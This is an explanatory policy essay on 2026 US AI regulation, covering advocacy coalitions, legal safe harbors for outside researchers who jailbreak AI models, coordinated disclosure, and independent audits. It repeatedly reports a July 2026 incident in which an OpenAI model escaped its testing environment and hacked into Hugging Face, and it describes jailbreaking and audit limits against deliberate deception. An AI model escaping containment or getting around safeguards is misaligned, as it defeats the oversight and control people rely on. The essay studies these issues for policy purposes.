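The 2023 communique and the 2026 letter have no signer in common. Both call for government rules and independent checks in place of companies' promises, the communique mainly because of present harms and the letter mainly because of possible catastrophes. This is roughly the pattern Sunstein described, except that the people in his examples were voting on the same proposal.

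### What civil rights groups and ethics institutes asked for

Civil rights groups and ethics institutes also wrote to Congress in the summer of 2026, mostly about other provisions. On July 16, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, wrote with other groups to a House Democratic commission on AI. They wanted any comprehensive AI law to be built on civil rights protections. Their requests included mandatory bias testing, privacy and data protections, strong enforcement, and remedies for people harmed. They also asked Congress to write disparate impact liability into law, which makes an organization liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

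One statute could require both bias testing and safety audits, but they involve different tests and often different companies. The two coalitions are closer on state law. The Leadership Conference wanted no preemption language, while the signers of the Senate letter accepted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

In June, AI Now, the digital rights group Access Now and the Center for AI and Digital Policy signed Check My Ads' letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, against a draft federal bill that would have banned state regulation of AI. The signers said the draft's transparency rules for the largest developers were worth having, but that Congress should pass them without the ban. Demand Progress (2026) published the same letter, and its affiliate Demand Progress Action signed the Senate letter three months later.

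Many of these groups also opposed a provision in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill, that would let financial firms test AI under exemptions from consumer protection law. Seventy-eight civil rights, labor, consumer and other organizations wrote against it on July 31 in Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026). AI Now, the American Civil Liberties Union and CDT signed another letter against it, which CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) summarizes.

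Nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups, including the Leadership Conference, the Legal Defense Fund and Common Cause, sent their own letter on September 14. They warned that a lender could get permission to stop collecting data on the race of mortgage applicants, which would make discrimination much harder to detect. They also cited a July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They argued that if AI could not be contained in a supervised test, Congress should not suspend the law to let banks experiment with AI on borrowers. The groups were defending fair lending rules with the kind of evidence that catastrophic-risk advocates usually cite.

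Common Cause signed that letter and, two days later, the one about advanced AI, so an organization can evidently support both agendas. AI Now and the Leadership Conference didn't necessarily refuse to sign the Senate letter. They may not have been asked, and the coalition that included AI Now and CDT was busy that week trying to stop a procedural vote on the CLARITY Act, scheduled for September 15.

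Some people on the left objected to the new alarm about advanced AI. The day before the Senate letter, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Congress could rely on existing laws. The 2023 communique also put enforcement of existing law first, but its signers wanted new laws as well.

### What a signature is worth as evidence

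Signing a letter requires little of an organization. Typically someone circulates a draft, a policy director approves it, and nobody gives up money or a bill they care about. A signature does show that an organization is willing to let its members, donors and allies see its name beside the others, which matters after the quarrel of 2023. But it doesn't show how hard the organization would work for the demand or what it would give up for it.

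Broad wording also makes signing easier. The Senate letter leaves almost entirely open how the rules would be designed and who would enforce them. It does not define "advanced AI" or say which agency should write the standards or who would choose and pay the auditors. It is more specific about trade-offs, telling Congress not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards.

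Individual signers may want more than the common text contains. *Tell Congress*, a petition from the youth group Design It For Us, calls for auditors embedded in frontier companies and regulators with the authority to block dangerous models. Other signers might accept those measures too, but signing the Senate letter doesn't commit them to doing so.

Shared funders can also make a coalition look broader than it is. If one foundation pays for AI work at several organizations, their agreement may partly reflect the foundation's priorities. Some funders take public positions on these laws. In a California Senate press release, the chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, praised SB 53 as a bill that "democratizes AI". This doesn't show that the firm paid any of the bill's supporters. Finding out how much the supporters' funding overlaps would require their grant records.

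Groups risk more by making threats or filing lawsuits than by signing statements, so these actions are better evidence of commitment. In October 2026, progressive groups sent demands on AI safety to political candidates. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that one of the groups, Guardrails Action, promised "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to regulation.

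In November two signers of the Senate letter, Public Citizen and The Alliance for Secure AI, joined two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs want to halt the development of advanced systems that they say proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks. A case like this can take years and a good deal of money, so a consumer group has now put real resources into a catastrophic-risk complaint. A catastrophic-risk group would show equal commitment to AI ethics concerns by paying to litigate over biased hiring software.

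## Should outside researchers be protected when they test AI without permission?

In March 2024, more than 350 people asked AI companies for legal protection for outside researchers, in an open letter solely about that subject. The organizations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 did not ask for it. These researchers test AI models that are already on sale. They usually have only a customer's account, which the developer can close. They don't have an auditor's agreement with the developer or an employee's inside view of the company.

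### How a test becomes a legal problem

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will write hate speech or explain how to acquire a weapon. She opens an account and accepts the terms of service, which include a usage policy that forbids such requests. The model refuses at first, so she tries a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safeguards. If it works, she has a finding but has also broken her contract with the company.

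The company can then suspend her account, and it may be able to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points to two American laws the company might use besides the contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows suits against people who bypass a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including software. Some violations of either law are also crimes.

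The paper's best-documented case is Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney readily reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees replacing them, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. It then added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

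Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how common or justified the suspensions were. They acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They cite no lawsuit by an AI company against a researcher. In the closest example, OpenAI sought dismissal of part of the New York Times' copyright suit, arguing that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

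Fear of legal action can change research even when no one sues. The researchers reported, from informal discussions with colleagues, that some people chose milder tests than the ones they thought important, or showed their results only to a few friends. Many preferred models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and test on their own machines without an account that could be suspended. Others had the impression that OpenAI's program for outside researchers favored people who knew its employees. These anecdotes come from people who went ahead with the work, so they leave out anyone who gave up for fear of being sued.

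### What the companies allowed

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers in early 2024. "Partial" in the table means a company met the criterion only in some respects.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its usage policy | Gives reasons for enforcement | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
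| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. They generally did not protect a researcher who got a model to produce racist text or instructions for a weapon. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any output that broke the rules, though it made no explicit legal promise.

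In January 2024, after reading a draft of the comparison but before it came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The wording left some doubt about which activities it protected, but this was the clearest concession any of the seven made to the proposal.

### The two safe harbors

The proposal asks companies for two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue over good-faith research into any flaw, including every kind of output that the company's usage policy prohibits. In return, researchers would obey the law and follow a vulnerability disclosure policy. It sets out when to report a flaw, how long to wait before publishing it and how to treat private data, with stricter rules for the most dangerous exploits. In a dispute, researchers would have to justify their conduct afterward, in court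 if necessary.

A company can waive only its own claims, so its promise not to sue researchers would not bind a prosecutor. This matters most for image and video generators, because producing some kinds of sexual imagery is a crime even when done as a test. For such cases, Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors. Their model was the Justice Department's 2022 policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

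A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. The technical safe harbor would protect against this, and Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to provide it.

One proposal is to let universities, nonprofits or a public body decide who gets research access, starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing power and other tools with researchers. Each partner would hold access keys that the developer could trace to it, and would be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

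The other is a fair process after a suspension. In the version they sketch, a researcher registers her plan in advance, with her affiliation, her timetable and the forbidden topics she intends to explore. If the company's systems flag her account, staff check three things:

- whether she belongs to a recognized research institution;
- whether the violations match the registered plan;
- whether she has kept to the disclosure rules.

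The company may suspend an account that isn't linked to a registration. If a registered researcher passes all three checks and the company still has concerns, it can suspend her but must give its reasons to her institution or supervisor. She could then appeal the company's decision, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a ruling in about 30 days.

### Who signed

The letter's signers included researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) named six: Percy Liang of Stanford, investigative journalist Julia Angwin, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, Deborah Raji, former European legislator Marietje Schaake and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University. Raji had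 also signed the 2023 summit communique.

These six lean toward AI ethics and the study of online platforms. So does ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which endorsed the letter and cited the Algorithmic Justice League's work on applying bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) to algorithmic harms. Support from catastrophic-risk advocates is less direct. FAR.AI, an AI safety organization that later signed the Senate letter, hosted a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. The paper thanks Dylan Hadfield-Menell for his comments and lists weapons of mass destruction among the dangers outsiders should be able to investigate. These links suggest interest and goodwill, but they are much weaker evidence of support than a signature.

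The case for protecting outside researchers doesn't depend much on which harm one fears, because researchers use the same methods to find very different flaws. The US Copyright Office examined a study of jailbreaks on topics including political lobbying, privacy violations and health advice, and noticed that the researchers' techniques and reporting methods hardly varied with the topic.

### The request for a copyright exemption

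The Copyright Office was reading such studies because supporters of protecting researchers wanted more than voluntary promises. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the office's head, can exempt certain activities from Section 1201. Security research already had an exemption. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another for research into bias in generative AI, and academics and security groups joined the effort.

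In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers asked for protection for "trustworthiness" research, which they defined as good-faith testing for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or harmful outputs. Researchers would have had to work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the system more trustworthy. The proposed exemption would not have protected them from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or any other law.

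The request had supporters in government. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that the existing exemption might cover only security research, and recommended that the Copyright Office consider how to cover work on bias and other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner wanted protection for research on both security and safety, and counted bias as a safety flaw. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the office must consult, also supported the researchers. Groups representing copyright owners objected that the proposed exemption was too broad and might cover DVD players.

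The office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it thought Section 1201 did not prohibit the research in the first place. Its reasoning, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024), turns on what counts as circumventing a technical lock:

- New accounts: a login system is a real lock, but most federal trial courts that have considered the point hold that someone who enters valid credentials has not circumvented it, even if the owner forbade the use. Breaking into the login system would be different.
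- Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time: these ask users to hold back, whereas a lock requires them to supply something, such as a password. Waiting longer between requests is closer to obeying the limit than evading it.
- Jailbreak prompts: a model's safeguards let through an almost endless variety of prompts, so they don't control access in the legal sense. A jailbreak may defeat their purpose, but the system appears to process it like any other prompt.

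The office also found the evidence of harm weak. In one study, researchers had to cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreaks led to suspension, but they did not say that copyright law had deterred them. Southen had opened two more accounts after his first bans and finished his project. Longpre and colleagues had argued for a technical safe harbor because legal safe harbors do not prevent suspensions. The office quoted that point as a reason why an exemption would not help.

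This is persuasive as a reading of Section 1201, but it has little bearing on whether researchers deserve protection in general. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, stressed that the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). The office noted that if Section 1201 had applied, the researchers would have had a good claim to fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work.

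Supporters Harley Geiger, who had represented the Hacking Policy Council before the office, and Tanvi Chopra called the outcome a partial win in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. If a company threatens a researcher under Section 1201 for jailbreaking, the researcher can now point to the office's reasoning. But that reasoning is not a safe harbor, because the CFAA still applies, and Section 1201 may too if someone breaks encryption to study a non-security flaw.

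In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office said in October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The existing protection for security research therefore looks likely to survive. The first comments on new and expanded exemptions are due on December 7, 2026, and the resulting rules will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

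### What companies and legislatures have done since

After the letter to the companies, its organizers appealed to the government. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) presented the lack of independent research partly as a danger to national security. They made the same appeal in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief written with three colleagues. The brief objected that company rules barred outsiders from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to the United States. It also reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, though this finding was based on the 2024 comparison.

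On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programs, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorized work (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). The second promise matters to people like Southen, whose findings could interest film studios as well as the developer. The framework covers research into safety and unexpected behavior as well as security, but it binds only companies that choose to adopt it.

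CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selects members of its red team network from applicants and assigns their work, sometimes only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, researchers should do no more than is needed to prove a flaw exists. Testers chosen by a company get access, but this doesn't help someone who wants to investigate a problem the company would rather leave alone.

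No American frontier AI law protects outside researchers who test AI without permission. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state measures in August 2026, including laws already passed in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Several mention good faith, but only for statements by developers or for employees who report wrongdoing, not for independent testing. The federal FRONTIER Act has no provision for security research either. The Justice Department's charging policy still exists, but under its own terms nobody can rely on it as a legal right.

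Disclose.io, which campaigns for policies that protect people who report security flaws, also thinks these laws could make it harder for researchers to use a model to test other computer systems with the owner's consent. Most of the laws and bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. A cautious developer might respond by blocking requests that resemble hacking, because the model often can't distinguish a hired tester from a criminal. Disclose.io admits that it is inferring this response, and that AI companies refused such requests before the laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI model, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff turned to a model they could run themselves.

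Disclose.io proposes a clause that could prevent this without weakening the laws. It states that nothing in the act requires a developer to restrict good-faith security research on systems that the user has permission to test. Connecticut's law already defines a cyberattack as *unauthorized* access, so authorized tests are not part of the danger that developers must plan for. Neither provision would protect someone who jailbreaks the model itself, so a bill would need separate language for that.

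### Impostors and independents

The most obvious objection to a safe harbor is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, not what they called themselves. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not qualify when their conduct was judged afterward, and could still be sued or prosecuted.

This argument works well for the legal safe harbor, which removes no barrier that stops a criminal today. It is less convincing for the technical one. Account suspension is among the few things that stop a person who tries hundreds of jailbreaks to get a recipe for a nerve agent, and judging that person's good faith after the model has produced the recipe would be too late. The technical safe harbor would not require the model to answer, but it would give a patient impostor more attempts. Longpre and colleagues concede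 that the risk of misuse needs more empirical study and that their proposal would benefit from engaging more fully with counterarguments.

Checking researchers in advance reduces this risk, but it also keeps people out. The first check in the proposed appeals plan is whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, and an artist working alone, as in the Midjourney case, might well fail it. The Algorithmic Justice League wants the communities that AI affects to take part in audits, and most of their members have no laboratory to vouch for them. Catastrophic-risk advocates have more reason to accept strict vetting, because the harm from one impostor with a working biological weapon would outweigh the benefits of many bias studies.

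The two camps could probably agree on rules that depend on the subject of the test. Anyone who followed the disclosure rules could test for discrimination, copyright infringement or bad medical advice without fear of suspension. Testing whether a model helps with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would require prior approval. These categories would sometimes overlap, since a general jailbreak found while testing for racist text may also get the model to give dangerous chemistry information, but the researcher could then switch to the stricter rules.

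### How to disclose a bias finding and a weapons finding

Security researchers customarily follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the company about a flaw privately, give it time to repair the flaw, and then publish. The Hacking Policy Council has said that the same practice should eventually apply to misbehavior by AI systems. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's terms forbid researchers to reveal a flaw without notice, but the company supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

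For AI, however, the right rules depend on what the researcher has found. Suppose she discovers that a chatbot recommends lower-paid jobs to applicants with names common among Black Americans. Publishing this gives an attacker almost nothing, but it helps applicants, regulators and employers who use the chatbot. They need the prompts, outputs and error rates to check the claim. Delay also does harm, because the chatbot keeps giving bad advice, and retraining it may take much longer than an ordinary software repair. A short notice period would let the company correct any mistake in the study, and after that the researcher should be free to publish everything.

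Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes the chatbot explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Both the prompt and the answer are hazardous, so she should report them privately to the developer. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so she should also report them to other developers through a channel they all trust. A government laboratory may have to judge whether the instructions would work. The public can learn that the flaw existed, how serious it was and whether the developer fixed it, without seeing the prompt. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall every copy, and there may never be a safe date for full publication.

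A security researcher can push a slow company to fix a flaw by threatening to publish it after a deadline, and the same threat would work for the bias finding. But publishing the pathogen prompt would mainly endanger people outside the company, so the researcher needs someone else to turn to if the company does nothing. This could be a public agency that can verify the flaw in secret and order a repair. A safe harbor that required silence about weapons findings without providing such a body would let the company ignore them.

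Researchers currently decide for themselves how to publish the outputs they get from AI systems. The studies that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed used warnings, a few selected examples, redactions or shortened answers, although one printed four complete outputs in an appendix. Longpre and colleagues found that people in the field disagreed about whether to warn companies before publishing and whether to release prompts at all. Shared rules would help both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates, but rules written only for weapons would suppress bias research, while dangerous instructions would circulate if the rules covered only bias.

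### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that the company is not the sole judge of a researcher's good faith. The developer has a conflict of interest, since the research most worth protecting may embarrass it. They quote the 2023 communique's warning that companies must not mark their own homework, and the same principle applies to deciding who may test their systems.

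The alternatives also have weaknesses. A court is independent, but it usually rules only after a lawsuit has begun, and the cost of defending one could deter a graduate student. A university reviewer would be cheaper and faster, but if developers chose the universities, they could pass over their harshest critics, a danger that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Under HackerOne's existing safe harbor for security research, parties who disagree are to look to common best practices (HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*). This is of limited use because the field has few settled practices for AI.

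AI ethics advocates would want reviewers who have no ties to the industry and know something about discrimination. For weapons research, catastrophic-risk advocates might want reviewers who can read classified material. One panel could include both kinds of expert, but a legislature or agency would still have to decide which applicants the panel must hear. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith, and extra support to those they have vetted. Disclose.io wants developers to define "vetted" in writing, so that people without an institutional affiliation can qualify.

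## What would an independent auditor check?

A researcher who tests a chatbot from a customer's account sees only its outputs. An auditor can ask for more, because the company has hired her or is legally required to cooperate. Both camps want audits, but the word already covers two very different jobs in American law. In New York City, an auditor compares how often hiring software selects people from different groups. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor will check whether a company that trains frontier models has kept its own promises about catastrophic risk.

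### New York's bias audit

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls it the first in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial products. The law applies to private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

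The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and picks 80 of the men (40%) and 50 of the women (25%) for interviews. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that did best. For women this gives:

25% ÷ 40% = 0.625

Under a long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, this tool would have had to pick 64 women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

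Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.625 may keep using it as long as the audit is recent and the summary is public. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant who sued could cite the published figure.

The ratio also misses other kinds of bias, and it doesn't measure accuracy. *Null Compliance* prefers the term "disparate impact" audit because the law requires auditors to measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal suit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Local Law 144 would not have required an auditor to check for age bias. *New Research* also describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. Software this inaccurate could still have a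 perfect impact ratio if it misjudged every group equally.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it. Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most tools are that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

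The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department handled complaints inconsistently and rarely looked for violations unprompted, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations in the same group. Some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the department's low count is not evidence that the companies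 complied.

### What ethics researchers want from an audit

AI ethics researchers foresaw several of these problems. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organizations involved in AI auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders of the field. Only 56 of those surveyed had taken part in an audit. Meredith Whittaker, then at AI Now, said in her interview that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, both for companies that build AI systems and for those that use them.

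They also wanted companies to disclose the main parts of an audit so that other experts could check it. They cited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, as a cautionary example. It hired a consultancy to audit its product, then let people read the report only if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Critics complained that HireVue had misrepresented the findings.

Another recommendation was to involve the people most likely to be harmed. Companies usually decide what an audit covers, and they think first of their customers. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of policing software, whose makers attend more to the needs of the police than to those of the neighborhoods being policed. Government experts can overlook the same people. NIST, the federal standards institute, tested face recognition software for years without measuring how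 accuracy differed between demographic groups, though it had the skill to do so. It began measuring this after an outside audit from the Algorithmic Justice League, and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

Ethics researchers also want audits to have consequences. Raji and colleagues point out that a company can ignore its auditor or use a favorable result to distract from other failings. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected its photographs. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no better than an internal review if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and need not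 act on the findings.

On paper, Local Law 144 meets the condition of a public report, but it gives job applicants no part in designing the audit and attaches no automatic consequence to a bad ratio. Established audits in other industries don't meet all these conditions either. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, in areas from children's toys to nursing homes, and only four required public disclosure.

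The two groups of researchers also define a "third-party" audit differently. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve the term for auditors with no contract with the company, which makes an accounting firm hired by a developer a second-party auditor, however strict it is. Raji and colleagues use the term for any outside body engaged to conduct an audit, and warn that this may include a paid consultant. Laws on frontier AI use it in this looser sense, so an AI ethics advocate and a catastrophic-risk advocate can both ask for third-party audits while disagreeing about whether the company may hire the auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* describes audits by researchers and civil society groups as vital to any system of oversight, but these audits often have to go ahead without the company's consent.

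### A plan for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit of a leading AI company could involve. Its 48 authors, who did not all endorse every claim, include Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047. Several authors work for organizations that test AI systems or certify products and that would gain business if audits became common.

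The proposed auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against regulations, industry standards and its own policies. She would look at four kinds of risk:

- Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and nonconsensual sexual images.
- Unintended behavior, from an AI agent that deletes important files to one that escapes human control.
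- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of customers' data.
- Harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm.

This list covers more than catastrophic risk. It includes deepfake pornography, which Bender and Hanna counted among the real threats of AI, and harms to users that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out. But the paper's examples do not include discrimination or the treatment of workers. The plan also covers only companies that train frontier models or greatly extend their abilities. A vendor that builds hiring software on someone else's model would fall outside it, though Brundage and colleagues say that high-risk uses also need their own assessments.

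They want the auditor to examine the whole company. An auditor who tested only a developer's main chatbot might find its safeguards sound and miss that the staff use a stronger, unreleased model with fewer safeguards. Her finding could also be out of date within days if engineers loosened a filter or gave the chatbot a new tool. The auditor should therefore see how the company uses its computing hardware and makes decisions, as well as how its models behave. The OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test, which an auditor limited to released products would have had no reason to examine.

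How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much she has seen. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an ordinary software connection, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
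| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about the models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

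At AAL-1, the auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful but far from proof that the model is safe, because she relied heavily on what the company told her. At AAL-2, she would rerun some of the company's own tests and ask staff whether they follow the written procedures.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though perhaps possible during 2027 with enough investment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and they count this review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Audits at the levels they recommend for now can catch carelessness but are poor at detecting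 deliberate deception by the company. People who fear that competition will push developers to cut corners therefore have reason to want higher levels.

Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public might get a summary or a redacted version. Ethics researchers ask for more disclosure, partly because bias results are safe to publish, unlike the details of a weapons test. A report could easily include the bias results and withhold the weapons details, but a company could also use a rule meant for weapons tests to hide embarrassing facts about bias.

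### The audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. California's SB 53 had also lost its audit requirement.

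The Illinois duty begins in January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Once a year, it must hire an outside auditor with access to experts in the safety of frontier models. These details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it.

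The auditor may see any material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can make her read it on its premises and forbid her to copy it or take notes. She must report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe any serious departures and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days.

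The main weakness of this audit is that the company writes much of the standard. The act lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but it doesn't set those thresholds. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and another promises to test once a year. If the first developer misses a test, its auditor must report a failure, but the second can release several untested models and still pass. An audit like this checks whether companies keep their promises, but it could also encourage them to promise less.

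The redactions are a weakness too. The company sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access to the report. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The attorney general may therefore need to make a further legal demand to see the most important evidence before deciding whether to sue.

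### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would require a similar compliance audit for large developers. Very large developers would also have to undergo a more demanding assessment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the thresholds, which are based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
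|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
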